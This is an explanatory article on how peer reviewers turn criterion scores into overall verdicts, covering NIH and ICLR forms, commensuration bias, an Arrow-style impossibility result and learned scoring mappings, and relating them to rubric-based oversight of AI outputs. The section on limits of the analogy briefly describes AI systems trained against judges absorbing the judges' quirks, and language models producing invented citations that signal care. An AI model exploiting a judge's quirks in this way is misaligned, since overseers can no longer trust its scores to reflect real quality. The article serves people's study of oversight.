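# How reviewers turn criterion scores into overall verdicts, and what this means for overseeing AI

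## Criterion scores, overall verdicts and the problem of overseeing AI

In peer review, experts judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. On many review forms, each expert gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict. A criterion score rates one aspect of the work, such as its novelty, soundness or clarity of writing. An overall verdict is a single score or recommendation for the work as a whole. Journals, conferences and funders base their decisions mainly on the verdict.

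Institutions rarely specify how reviewers should turn criterion scores into an overall verdict. Two reviewers can therefore score a paper identically on every criterion and still recommend opposite outcomes. This lack of a rule also matters to people who supervise AI systems, because much of what these systems now produce has no correct answer to check it against. Supervisors instead ask judges, human or AI, to rate the output on several criteria and then give a verdict.

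### Two review forms

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, long used a form with five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach (the research methods) and environment (the institution and its resources). Under the 2012 version of NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure*, a few reviewers score each application on every criterion in whole numbers from 1 (essentially no weaknesses) to 9 (very few strengths). They also give an overall impact score, on the same scale, for how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. The full committee then meets, and every member without a conflict of interest gives an impact score. NIH averages these scores and multiplies by ten, so final scores run from 10 to 90. The committee does not discuss applications that it unanimously judges less competitive. These keep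 their criterion scores but get no numerical impact score.

NIH also gives reviewers a table that describes each score level. A 2 means "extremely strong with negligible weaknesses", a 5 means strong but with at least one moderate weakness, and an 8 means a few strengths and a few major weaknesses. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights or descriptions like these.

The NIH rubric has no weights, and deliberately so. NIH told reviewers that the impact score is not an average of the criterion scores and that they should weigh each criterion by its importance to the work proposed. An application with moderate scores on several criteria can earn an excellent verdict if it does very well on the one that matters most to it. The reverse can happen too. NIH's own example is a project that is not innovative by its nature but that may be essential to its field. (In 2025 NIH regrouped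 the five criteria into three factors.)

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, uses a shorter form. In 2026 it asked reviewers to rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution as 1 (poor), 2 (fair), 3 (good) or 4 (excellent), and then to give an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A 4 means "marginally below the acceptance threshold" and a 6 means marginally above it. There is no 5, so reviewers have to lean one way or the other. The ICLR reviewer guide lists questions to consider first: what problem the paper addresses, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. The guide has no formula for combining the answers. Reviewers are asked to support their recommendation with "one or two key reasons", so they can base it on a single criterion.

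### From criterion scores to a verdict

Sociologists use the word commensuration for the conversion of unlike qualities into one measure. A price, for example, puts dissimilar goods on one scale. *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) applied the idea to reviewing. A reviewer commensurates when deciding how much novelty makes up for a weak method. Journals, NIH and the US National Science Foundation word their forms differently, but all ask for several judgements and then one overall verdict on a single scale. Lee cites evidence that reviewers weigh the criteria differently even when given identical instructions.

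The rule that takes a reviewer from criterion scores to a verdict, whether the reviewer could state it or not, is the reviewer's mapping. In mathematical terms it is a function. The three ICLR criteria, with four levels each, allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of scores, and a mapping assigns a rating to each of them. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, write this as

*y* = *f*(*x*) + *w*,

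where *x* is the set of criterion scores, *f* the mapping, *y* the overall rating, and *w* whatever else moved the rating on that occasion. They assume only that *f* never goes down when a criterion score goes up. By fitting one such function to 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions to ICLR 2026, they estimated the community mapping, the one that best fits the reviews of the whole group. An individual's own mapping is much harder to recover, because the average ICLR reviewer writes only about four reviews.

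Commensuration bias is distortion that enters at this step. For Lee, it can mean that a reviewer weighs the criteria in a biased way, for example out of idiosyncrasy or prejudice, or that reviewers as a group weigh them in a way that works against the aims of science, for example by giving novelty too little credit. Kitch and Shah use the term more narrowly, for the distance between a review's actual overall rating and the rating that the community mapping gives for the same criterion scores. If the mapping gives 4.8 for a set of scores, a reviewer who gave those scores and rated the paper 6 is 1.2 points away. This distance measures how unusual a rating is, not whether it is wrong. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a reviewer may have a good reason that none of the criteria captures.

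Inter-reviewer noise is unwanted variation between the verdicts that different reviewers give the same work. Two sources of it are differences in how reviewers turn criterion scores into verdicts and differences in their opinions of the work. We can't separate these sources using verdicts alone, which is the main reason to study criterion scores.

Criterion scores are subject to the halo effect, in which a general impression of a work tends to influence the scores for its separate aspects. A reviewer who likes a paper may find its methods sounder and its prose clearer than a neutral reader would. The overall verdict then affects the criterion scores as well as being affected by them. Under the NIH procedure, a reviewer whose opinion changes at the meeting should edit the criterion scores to match the critique and the overall score. A close fit between criterion scores and verdicts is therefore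 weak evidence that reviewers first judged the parts and then added them up. Some may have started with a holistic judgement of the work and filled in the criterion scores afterwards.

### Same scores, different verdicts

Real reviews show that the two sources of disagreement can occur separately. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, has republished reviews from ICLR 2026 with their scores. The table shows three pairs of these reviews, with both reviews in a pair covering the same paper.

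| Paper | Reviewer | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LaVCa* | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| *LaVCa* | B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| *Teach to Reason Safely* | C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| *Teach to Reason Safely* | D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| *OpenAVS* | E | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| *OpenAVS* | F | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

*LaVCa* presents a method that uses a language model to write captions for what each small region of the brain's visual cortex responds to. Reviewers A and B gave it the same three criterion scores and raised the same main objection, that the method predicts which images excite a region most although the brain scans already contain that information. Yet A put the paper just above the threshold and B just below it. As far as the review form can show, they agree about the paper and differ only in how they turn criterion scores into an overall verdict.

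The reviews don't include the rules behind their ratings, but two simple rules would produce the split. If A averages the scores, the result is (3 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2.67, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and A leans towards acceptance. If B uses the lowest score, the result is 2, which is below the midpoint, and B leans towards rejection. Under B's floor rule, high scores on some criteria cannot make up for a low score on another. Rereading the paper would not resolve the disagreement, because the reviewers would have to agree on how much a modest contribution should count against a sound paper, which depends on what the conference is for.

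*Teach to Reason Safely* is about training AI models that reason about images, and its reviewers C and D also gave ratings two points apart. Here their criterion scores and comments differ too. C called the motivation "really good". D objected that the paper blames reasoning itself for making models less safe without ruling out a simpler cause, too few safety examples in the training data. That dispute is about the research, and a controlled experiment could help to resolve it. If ICLR made every reviewer use the same mapping from criterion scores to overall ratings, A and B would have to give the same rating, but C and D would still disagree about soundness.

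The opposite happens in the reviews of *OpenAVS*, a method for picking out the objects that make the sounds in a video. Reviewers E and F disagree about soundness but both give an overall verdict of 4, so anyone who compared only the verdicts would count them as agreeing.

Reviewers who give the same scores may still hold different opinions. Each score on a four-point scale covers a wide range of opinions, so A may have thought the contribution a strong 2 and B a weak 2. Thousands of reviews are more informative than one pair, but a larger sample does not make the scale finer.

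### Judging AI outputs without an answer key

Some AI outputs, such as code with tests or the answer to a sum, are easy to check. Research proposals, long reports and advice are harder. The value of a research proposal becomes clear only after somebody has spent months on it, and nobody learns what the rejected proposals would have led to. A long report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one fact its reader needed. Advice about a career or a lawsuit takes effect late, and its results are hard to separate from everything else that happens in the meantime.

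Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to check unaided. Difficulty and volume are separate problems. An expert may be able to judge any one output but not have time to judge a hundred thousand. Even with unlimited time, the expert may not be able to tell whether a plan is good.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into the second of these problems in *TASTE*, which tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They point out that much of this research involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet, or working out what a model believes and intends. There was no answer key, so they used human judgement instead. They had an AI model write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score each one from 1 to 5 overall and on two narrower aspects. Before discussing the proposals with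 each other, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only an estimated 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

Overseers can make judgement more orderly by giving judges a rubric, or by using an AI judge to assess large numbers of outputs. An AI judge is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that scores or compares outputs. Some developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training. Each of these methods depends on some way of turning criterion scores into a verdict, so overseers still have to decide which way is right.

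Peer review is probably the best-recorded case of this kind of judgement. Several experts assess the same work on a fixed form before anyone can know how it will turn out, and the institution keeps their criterion scores alongside the verdict. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, which accepted 27.4% of valid submissions. That year's scores are also unusually close to individual first opinions, because the organisers reset every score to what it had been before authors replied to their reviews. They did this after someone exploited a software flaw to leak the reviewers' identities, which was followed by reports of threats and collusion.

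### Limits of the analogy

Reviewers have mostly judged work by people, and they have learned which surface signs to trust. A full and careful reference list used to suggest that the author had read the literature. In 2026, ICLR found many submissions that cited nonexistent documents, which it attributed to the use of language models. Criteria that work well on human authors may work less well on a system that can produce signs of care without having done careful work. Some reviewers also had a language model write their reviews.

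Scale is another difference. A person who reviews four papers can spend hours on each, but ICLR's organisers had to check the quality of more than 75,000 reviews. They concluded that human judgement alone could not do it, so they ran two automatic detectors over every review and passed any that both flagged as entirely AI-written to the senior researchers in charge of the papers. They were able to check for invented references more thoroughly, though whether a reference exists is a factual question that can be settled by looking it up. Software searched for suspect entries, and at least three people looked at every paper it flagged.

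The analogy is weakest on optimisation. Authors adapt to reviewers. Lee describes grant applicants who play down the most original parts of their proposals, and scientists who use questionable methods because journals prefer statistically significant results. These distortions built up even though authors get only a few verdicts on each paper, often months after writing it. A developer who trains an AI system against a judge can collect millions of verdicts and adjust the system after every batch. A quirk in how the judge turns criterion scores into a verdict can therefore shape the system's output, even if the quirk is too slight for any author to notice.

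## What theory says about combining criteria

### Bias at the combining step

Lee argued that the step from criterion scores to a verdict needs separate attention, because reviewers who learn to assess novelty more accurately will hardly change their verdicts if they give novelty little weight. She compared the problem with one the philosopher Thomas Kuhn had raised about scientific theories. Scientists want a theory to be accurate, broad and fruitful, but they have no agreed formula for trading one virtue against another, so two scientists can hold the same values and prefer different theories.

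Lee thinks journals give too much weight to significance, which in practice often means statistical significance. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and a study that fails to find one has a null result. Lee cites a study of 4,600 papers in which the share of significant results ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. In a survey, 72% of social science editors considered new effects more important than repeat studies that confirm an earlier finding. Although an editor may have a good reason to prefer the exciting paper each time, anyone who later pools the published studies will overestimate the effect, because the null results are missing.

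These figures are only indirect evidence about how reviewers weigh criteria. Lee reports that most null results go missing before review, because authors who expect a rejection don't submit them. Those authors are responding to what they believe reviewers want, and that belief could be wrong or out of date.

Lee thinks funders give method too much weight and novelty too little. An analysis of 32,546 NIH applications from 2010 estimated how much the impact score changed when one criterion score changed by a point and the others stayed the same. The change was 6.7 points for approach and 1.4 for innovation. (Lee found a 6.7-point change awkward on a 9-point scale, but the figures make more sense on NIH's final scale of 10 to 90.) Lee counts the heavy weight on method as a bias because the funders say they want to advance the frontiers of knowledge. Without such a goal, it would not necessarily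 be one. Besides getting little credit for innovation, novel proposals may also lose points on approach. In a survey of 288 reviewers for an NIH programme for pioneering research, reviewers associated the most innovative projects with methodological risk, such as unproven equipment.

Lee lists several remedies without ranking them. A journal can drop a criterion, as *PLOS ONE* and *PeerJ* did when they asked reviewers to judge technical soundness but not significance. A funder can add one, as the National Science Foundation (NSF) did with the potential to transform a field. Programme officers can fund very novel projects despite lower verdicts, though NSF's officers reported spending only 1% to 3% of their resources this way. Funding a larger share of applications may help too. At the Research Council of Norway, reviewers and officers gave novelty more consideration in programmes with higher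 funding rates.

### Two types of commensuration bias

Lee's argument depends on a view of what science needs. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, used narrower definitions that don't depend on such a view and concluded that grant reviewers often cannot avoid bias.

Heesen distinguishes two types of bias. Proposal-independent bias means favouring one criterion whatever the proposal. He counts only the extreme case, in which the proposal with the higher score on the favoured criterion always gets the higher verdict and the other criteria at most break ties. Proposal-dependent bias means giving two proposals identical criterion scores but different verdicts. A reviewer might do this out of prejudice against an applicant, or by marking a proposal down because of the other proposals in the pile.

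Both *LaVCa* reviewers gave criterion scores of 3, 3 and 2 but disagreed on the overall rating. This does not show proposal-dependent bias, because each reviewer may have used a single mapping from scores to ratings throughout. Showing that bias would require one reviewer to give two papers the same criterion scores but different overall ratings.

### Four conditions that no rule can meet

Heesen's main argument is about one reviewer who scores several proposals. The reviewer fills in a table with a row for each proposal and a column for each criterion, and a rule turns the table into verdicts. The rule may use the whole table at once, so it is more general than a mapping, which takes one proposal's scores at a time. Heesen argues that an unbiased rule must meet four conditions.

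*Universal domain* requires the rule to produce verdicts for every possible table of scores. Heesen defends this requirement by arguing that criterion scores are partly subjective, so odd combinations will occur even if, for example, every highly innovative proposal has a capable investigator.

*Weak Pareto* requires that if one proposal scores higher than another on every criterion, it also gets a higher verdict. A reviewer who violates this condition prefers a proposal that she rated worse on every criterion.

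*Non-dominance* requires that no single criterion settles every comparison. It rules out proposal-independent bias.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition most open to dispute, requires that the ranking of two proposals depend only on those two proposals' scores. Suppose one proposal compares antibiotics and another looks for genetic causes of heart disease. If the pile already contains several strong proposals on antibiotics, a reviewer may sensibly favour the genetics proposal, and in a different pile she may favour the other. Heesen points out that NIH forbids this ("Don't compare one application to another"), but his argument does not depend on NIH's rules. He suggests adding a criterion for uniqueness to the form, so that the proposals' scores can change with the pile. Ranking two identically scored proposals differently is bias unless the reviewer has a good reason,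 which the form should let her record in a criterion score.

Heesen admits that this makes the condition almost true by definition. It also requires the form to have a criterion for every good reason a reviewer might have, but ICLR's form has only three.

The argument also needs assumptions about what the scores mean. Heesen assumes that they are at best like temperatures in Celsius, where differences have a meaning but the zero point is arbitrary, and that each criterion has a separate scale. A reviewer can then say that one proposal is more novel than another, perhaps by a wide margin, but not that a proposal is more novel than it is rigorous. Doubling every novelty score then changes only the unit, so the final ranking should stay the same.

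Under these assumptions, no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more proposals. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the original theorem in 1951, and Amartya Sen later generalised it. Arrow's theorem is about voters who rank options, and in Heesen's version the criteria take the place of the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the matching conditions for elections, in which a ban on dictators corresponds to Heesen's non-dominance.

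### A cycle with three proposals

A small example shows where ordinary rules fail. A reviewer scores three proposals, and higher is better.

| Proposal | Significance | Rigour | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the reviewer prefers whichever of two proposals wins on more criteria. A beats B on significance and novelty, B beats C on significance and rigour, and C beats A on rigour and novelty. These preferences form a circle, so no set of verdicts can express them. A's verdict would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

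Adding up the scores avoids the circle and gives every proposal a total of 6. But if the reviewer doubles the novelty scores, the totals become 8 for A, 7 for B and 9 for C, so C wins. If she doubles the significance scores instead, the totals are 9, 8 and 7, so A wins. Under Heesen's assumption, neither change adds any information about the proposals.

She could protect herself against changes of unit by using only the order of the proposals on each criterion, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. All three proposals again get 6 points. Suppose she then rereads C and raises its significance score above B's but not above A's. B drops to third place on significance and 5 points in total, while A stays at 6. A now ranks above B although neither proposal's scores changed, which breaks independence.

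Finally, she could rank by significance and use the other criteria only to break ties. This gives A, then B, then C, whatever the units, but it violates non-dominance. The example does not prove the theorem, which covers every possible rule.

### Ways out, and what they ask of a rubric's designer

Heesen says one can read the theorem as a list of options, because each assumption or condition a designer gives up makes some rule possible.

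One option is to make the criteria comparable so that reviewers can add up the scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen drew a similar lesson from Arrow's theorem, that rankings alone contain too little information for good social choices. A rubric's designer has to say how many points on one criterion equal a point on another, and describe the score levels so that reviewers can apply that conversion. ICLR's form partly does this. A 3 means "good" for soundness, presentation and contribution, so a reviewer can say that a paper's soundness (3) is better than its contribution (2). Adding the scores would also require the step from "fair" to "good" to be worth the same on each criterion, which is less clear.

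Heesen doubts that reviewers find comparisons across criteria informative, and he accepts that his result fails if they do. This doubt is probably the weakest point in his argument, because reviewers already trade criteria against each other whenever they give a verdict. They must have some idea of how much rigour they would give up for more novelty, even if the scores on the form do not record it. Philosophers have also questioned the underlying view of measurement. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* argues that an impossibility theorem about combining dimensions measured on different kinds of scale relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation. The paper defends no particular method of combining them and suggests that probably no single method suits every case.

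Adding reviewers does not solve the problem. If reviewers use their overall scales in the same way, a funder can average their verdicts, as NIH does, without breaking any condition for combining reviewers. Morreau (2016) found in *Grading in Groups* that such combined grades are sometimes reliable when everyone is known to share the same grading thresholds, and often unreliable otherwise. But Heesen cites a further theorem showing that if the criteria remain incomparable, a funder that works from every reviewer's criterion scores still has to let one criterion dominate or give up another condition, even if reviewers use their scales in the same way.

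Another option is to restrict the combinations of scores that can occur. If the proposals can be arranged along a line, say from cautious to bold, so that the scores on each criterion peak at one proposal and fall away on either side, then choosing by a majority of the criteria gives a proper ranking, at least with an odd number of criteria. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no such line exists for a cycle like the one above. With three proposals on a line, the middle one can never come last on any criterion, but A is last on rigour, B on novelty and C on significance, so none of them can go in the middle. A designer would have to choose criteria that never conflict in this way, or tell reviewers to leave some combinations without a verdict. But the designer doesn't control which proposals are submitted, and one reason for having several criteria is that they do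 conflict.

The remaining option is to let one criterion dominate, as journals do when they judge only soundness. The designer then has to defend the choice of criterion. The other criteria may matter more than they seem to, because they break every tie, and a coarse scale produces many ties. If a conference ranked papers first by soundness on a four-point scale, thousands of papers would share a score, and the next criterion would determine their order. Lee suggests using coarse scores on purpose, so that a funder can break ties according to its own policies, such as a preference for innovation.

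Funders could also rely less on verdicts. Heesen mentions proposals to fund research by lottery after a light screening, which would remove commensuration bias but might have other drawbacks. He also warns that his argument may not apply to journals, which accept papers one at a time against a threshold rather than ranking a batch.

### Three shapes for a mapping

A designer who treats the criteria as comparable still has to choose how the scores combine. Kitch and Shah describe three mappings that are common in economics. For three criterion scores *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ with weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and leaving out constants that only rescale the result, they are:

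- Weighted sum: *f*(*x*) = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *cx*₃. A high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate.
- Leontief: *f*(*x*) = min(*ax*₁, *bx*₂, *cx*₃). The lowest weighted score decides the verdict.
- Cobb-Douglas: *f*(*x*) = *x*₁ᵃ × *x*₂ᵇ × *x*₃ᶜ. The scores multiply, and the weights are powers.

The next table applies them to three imaginary papers on a four-point scale. The weights are one third each for the weighted sum and Cobb-Douglas, and 1 each for Leontief.

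| Paper | Soundness | Clarity | Novelty | Weighted sum | Cobb-Douglas | Leontief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.17 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.52 | 1 |

Q ranks first under the weighted sum and Cobb-Douglas, but P ranks first under Leontief. The weighted sum ties P with R, whose soundness is poor. Cobb-Douglas puts R clearly below P, because a low score shrinks the whole product. Improving any score below 4 would raise R's weighted sum, but only better soundness would raise its Leontief score.

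Raising a criterion's weight makes a low score on it more damaging under the weighted sum and Cobb-Douglas, but less damaging under Leontief. Suppose a designer wants soundness to matter more and doubles its weight relative to the others. Under the weighted sum, Q falls from 3.33 to 3.00 and R from 3.00 to 2.50. Under Cobb-Douglas, Q falls to 2.83, below P. These are the changes the designer wanted. Under Leontief, however, Q's weighted soundness rises from 2 to 4, so its verdict becomes 4 and it overtakes P, which stays at 3. To make soundness matter more under Leontief, the designer would have to lower its weight.

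The mappings also need different kinds of comparison between criteria. A weighted sum needs a rate of exchange between points on different criteria. An unweighted Leontief mapping needs only comparisons of level, such as whether a paper's soundness is lower than its novelty. Cobb-Douglas needs each scale to have a true zero, but the scales can use different units, because doubling every novelty score multiplies all the verdicts by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. Heesen notes that his theorem would not apply to scales with a true zero, but he thinks such scales are unrealistic because reviewers would have to claim, for example, that one proposal is twice as innovative as another.

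Rubrics for AI outputs usually use a weighted sum. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a judge decides which criteria an output meets, adds up their points and divides by the total positive points available. This assumes that each criterion contributes independently of the others. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), all criteria have equal weight, and an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than a correct one because it includes a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because an output can earn credit several times for the same property. A designer could fix the France example by giving correctness more weight than all the minor criteria together, but would have to raise that weight whenever they added another minor criterion. Under a floor rule for correctness, the wrong answer would fail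 however many minor criteria it met.

Researchers who study real verdicts often assume a weighted sum too, and Kitch and Shah prove that this can badly misrepresent what reviewers care about. For example, a reviewer might give a proposal 1 if it is both feasible and novel, and 0 otherwise, so that the two criteria matter equally. She reads one proposal with both qualities, two that are only feasible and one that is only novel. The weighted sum that best fits her verdicts (by least squares, without a constant) gives feasibility a weight of 0.2 and novelty a weight of 0.4. Novelty looks twice as important only because more of the proposals she read lacked it. The NIH figures of 6.7 and 1.4 also come from a regression, so they may partly reflect which applications NIH received.

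### Learning the mapping from reviews

In 2013 the organisers of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the largest in the field, tried to write a mapping from criterion scores to recommendations by hand. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria. The organisers wanted to favour exciting papers over safe ones, so they told reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. A paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else would qualify. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Writing such a mapping is difficult because eight criteria with six levels each allow about 1.7 million combinations of scores.

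Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, who recount this episode, proposed learning the mapping from the reviews themselves. They assume that each reviewer has a monotone mapping, meaning that raising a criterion score never lowers the verdict. They then look for the single monotone mapping *f* that lies closest to all the verdicts in the data. If reviewer *i* gives paper *a* the criterion scores *x*ᵢₐ and the verdict *y*ᵢₐ, the best *f* is the one that minimises

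*L*(*p*, *q*) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |*y*ᵢₐ − *f*(*x*ᵢₐ)|ᵖ )^(*q*/*p*) ]^(1/*q*).

The inner sum runs over the papers one reviewer assessed and measures how far *f* is from that reviewer's verdicts. The outer sum combines these distances across reviewers. A larger *p* gives more weight to large errors on single papers, and a larger *q* gives more weight to the reviewers whom *f* fits worst. The organisers can then apply *f* to the criterion scores in each review to get a new verdict.

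Nobody knows the correct verdicts, so Noothigattu and colleagues could not choose *p* and *q* by testing which values work best. They looked instead at a simplified case in which it is clear how a good method should behave. In this case every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on the criterion scores, so they disagree only about how to combine them. The authors then required three properties, or axioms:

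- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same verdict, the learned mapping gives it that verdict too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's verdicts, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's at every position, the learned mapping does not put it below the other paper.
- Strategyproofness: a reviewer cannot bring the learned verdicts closer to their own opinions by misreporting those opinions.

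They proved that only *p* = *q* = 1 satisfies all three. With these values, the formula adds up the absolute differences between actual and predicted verdicts. In the simplified case, each paper gets the median of its verdicts (the lower of the middle two if there is an even number). A reviewer whose verdict is already above the median cannot change the median by giving a higher verdict.

Other values of *p* and *q* fail in simple examples. With *q* = 2, a reviewer can gain by exaggerating. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the learned verdict is 0.5, but if the first reviewer reports 2 instead, it becomes 1, which is what that reviewer wanted. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, the method violates efficiency. If three reviewers give one paper the verdicts 2, 0 and 0, and another paper 0, 1 and 0, the first paper has the better set of verdicts, but the method gives it 0.25 and the other paper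 0.30.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Their data contained 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers by 1,725 reviewers, with scores from 1 to 10 for originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and for the overall verdict. On average, a reviewer's verdicts were 0.47 points away from the learned mapping. This close fit is partly due to the method's flexibility. Five criteria with ten levels each allow 100,000 combinations, so the mapping can closely match individual verdicts where there are few reviews. Kitch and Shah, who later fitted a monotone mapping with a penalty for complexity, warn of this kind of overfitting in small samples.

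The learned mapping was close to a weighted sum for technical quality and significance, both of which strongly influenced the verdict. Writing and relevance mattered only at the extremes. Very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it, but differences in between mattered little. A weighted sum cannot represent this pattern, because it counts each extra point for writing the same.

The researchers then ranked the papers by the median of their new verdicts and selected as many as the conference had accepted. The two sets overlapped by 79.2%, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have lost their places. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that their set is better than one chosen by a handmade rule because it reflects the community's opinion, but the overlap is not evidence of this. It also doesn't isolate the effect of commensuration bias, since organisers can consider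 discussions and other factors when they decide. In a separate test, the researchers kept one random review per paper and learned the mapping again. Only about 60% of the papers selected this way matched those selected using all the reviews, which suggests that whether a paper is selected still depends heavily on who reviews it, even when every review goes through a common mapping.

The method avoids Heesen's theorem by dropping its assumption about scales. It infers how much of one criterion offsets another from the trade-offs reviewers make, and it assumes that a given score means the same in every review. It can therefore correct for idiosyncratic reviewers, but not for the kind of bias that worries Lee most. If most reviewers give novelty too little credit, the learned mapping will too, and it will also correct the few who give it more.

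### Objections, and the method in use

*No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) objects that the median ignores too much. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both papers get a verdict of 8, although the second is clearly ahead. The paper proposes a stronger axiom, consistency, under which a paper with a strictly better set of verdicts must get a strictly higher result. Setting *p* and *q* to the same value above 1 satisfies this axiom. But the paper also proves that no continuous method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together. A method that responds to every improvement in a verdict lets reviewers gain by exaggerating.

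The other, more damaging objection is that the proof for *p* = *q* = 1 assumes all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, which real reviewers don't. Barceló and colleagues show that without this assumption the three axioms fail for every finite choice of *p* and *q*. Rewording the axioms to take criterion scores into account restores consensus and, for some values including *p* = *q* = 1, efficiency, but not strategyproofness. A tiny change in one criterion score can also cause a large jump in a paper's result.

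An example adapted from their proof shows how. Three reviewers score papers S and T on a single criterion and then give a verdict.

| Reviewer | S: criterion score | S: verdict | T: criterion score | T: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Reviewer 1 gave T a criterion score of 5.9 and a verdict of 8, but two reviews with a criterion score of 6 have a verdict of only 4. A monotone mapping cannot give 5.9 a higher verdict than 6, and the two low verdicts outweigh the single high one, so the method lowers reviewer 1's verdict on T to 4. T's verdicts are then 4, 4 and 8, and their median is 4. If reviewer 1's criterion score for T had been 6.1, there would be no conflict, and T's verdicts would be 8, 4 and 8. Raising one score by 0.2 would therefore double the median to 8. Most forms allow only whole numbers, so the smallest possible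 change is a full point, but a paper's result can still depend on how other people scored a different paper.

The example has only one criterion, so the difficulty comes from this method and not from combining criteria. Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative that fits a weighted sum to each reviewer and then combines the weights. It removes the jumps and satisfies consistency but not consensus, and it cannot capture mappings like the one for writing at IJCAI. It would also need more data per reviewer than conferences have. With ICLR's three criteria, a weighted sum with a constant has four unknowns, and an average reviewer there writes about four reviews.

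AAAI used the learned mapping for its 2022 conference, where reviewers again scored papers on eight criteria. Gouk and Shah, in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, report that the overall verdict in 177 reviews differed from the mapping's by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale. The largest gap was 7 points. The organisers notified the people who handled these papers, the conference's equivalent of associate editors. Kitch and Shah write that several other AI conferences and some admissions processes have also used the method.

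Using the mapping to flag reviews for a person to check is safer than letting it replace verdicts. If a sudden jump like the one for paper T causes a wrong flag, an editor can read the review and ignore the flag. But the flag still depends on what counts as normal. Gouk and Shah also counted two reviews as inconsistent if one had scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, but no higher verdict. The two *OpenAVS* reviews fit this definition because they differ only in soundness and have the same verdict. Yet the lowest score in both is 2, so two reviewers who both judge a paper by its lowest score would give the same verdict. Gouk and Shah do not report whether any editor changed a decision after a notification, or how many of the 177 reviewers had a good reason that the eight criteria missed.

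## What grant records show about the weight of each criterion

NIH reviewers have scored applications on the same set of criteria since fiscal year 2010, and NIH's main research grant, the R01, attracts about 30,000 applications a year. That is enough data to estimate how much each criterion counts towards the verdict. But the scores come from ordinary reviewing, not an experiment, so the estimated weights don't directly measure what reviewers value.

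### Approach outweighs the other criteria

Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed 123,707 R01 applications from fiscal years 2010 to 2013. Panels discussed 71,651 of them, and NIH funded 21,326. For each application, the researchers averaged the reviewers' scores on each of the five criteria, then looked for the weighted sum of the averages that best predicted the final impact score, which runs from 10 (best) to 90 (worst).

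The weights, or regression coefficients, were 7.6 for approach, 3.4 for significance, 1.4 for innovation, 1.0 for investigators and −0.2 for environment. Each is the expected difference in impact score between two applications one point apart on that criterion and equal on the others. An application with an approach score one point worse would need a significance score about 2.2 points better to make up for it. The approach and innovation weights are close to the 6.7 and 1.4 that Lee cited from a smaller analysis of 2010 applications.

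The model also has an interaction term for approach and significance, which lets the effect of each depend on the other. Its coefficient was −0.8. The model's baseline score of 35.8 is almost the same as the average impact score, so the coefficients seem to describe changes from an average application. If so, a one-point improvement in approach improves the impact score by 8.4 points when significance is a point better than average, but by only 6.8 when it is a point worse. A weighted sum cannot represent this dependence, but a Cobb-Douglas mapping can because it multiplies the scores. The effect is small enough that a weighted sum is still a good approximation.

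Together the criterion scores explained 74.8% of the variation in impact scores. When Eblen and colleagues added many facts about the application, the applicant and the institution, the share rose only to 75.7%. Those facts alone explained 16.9%.

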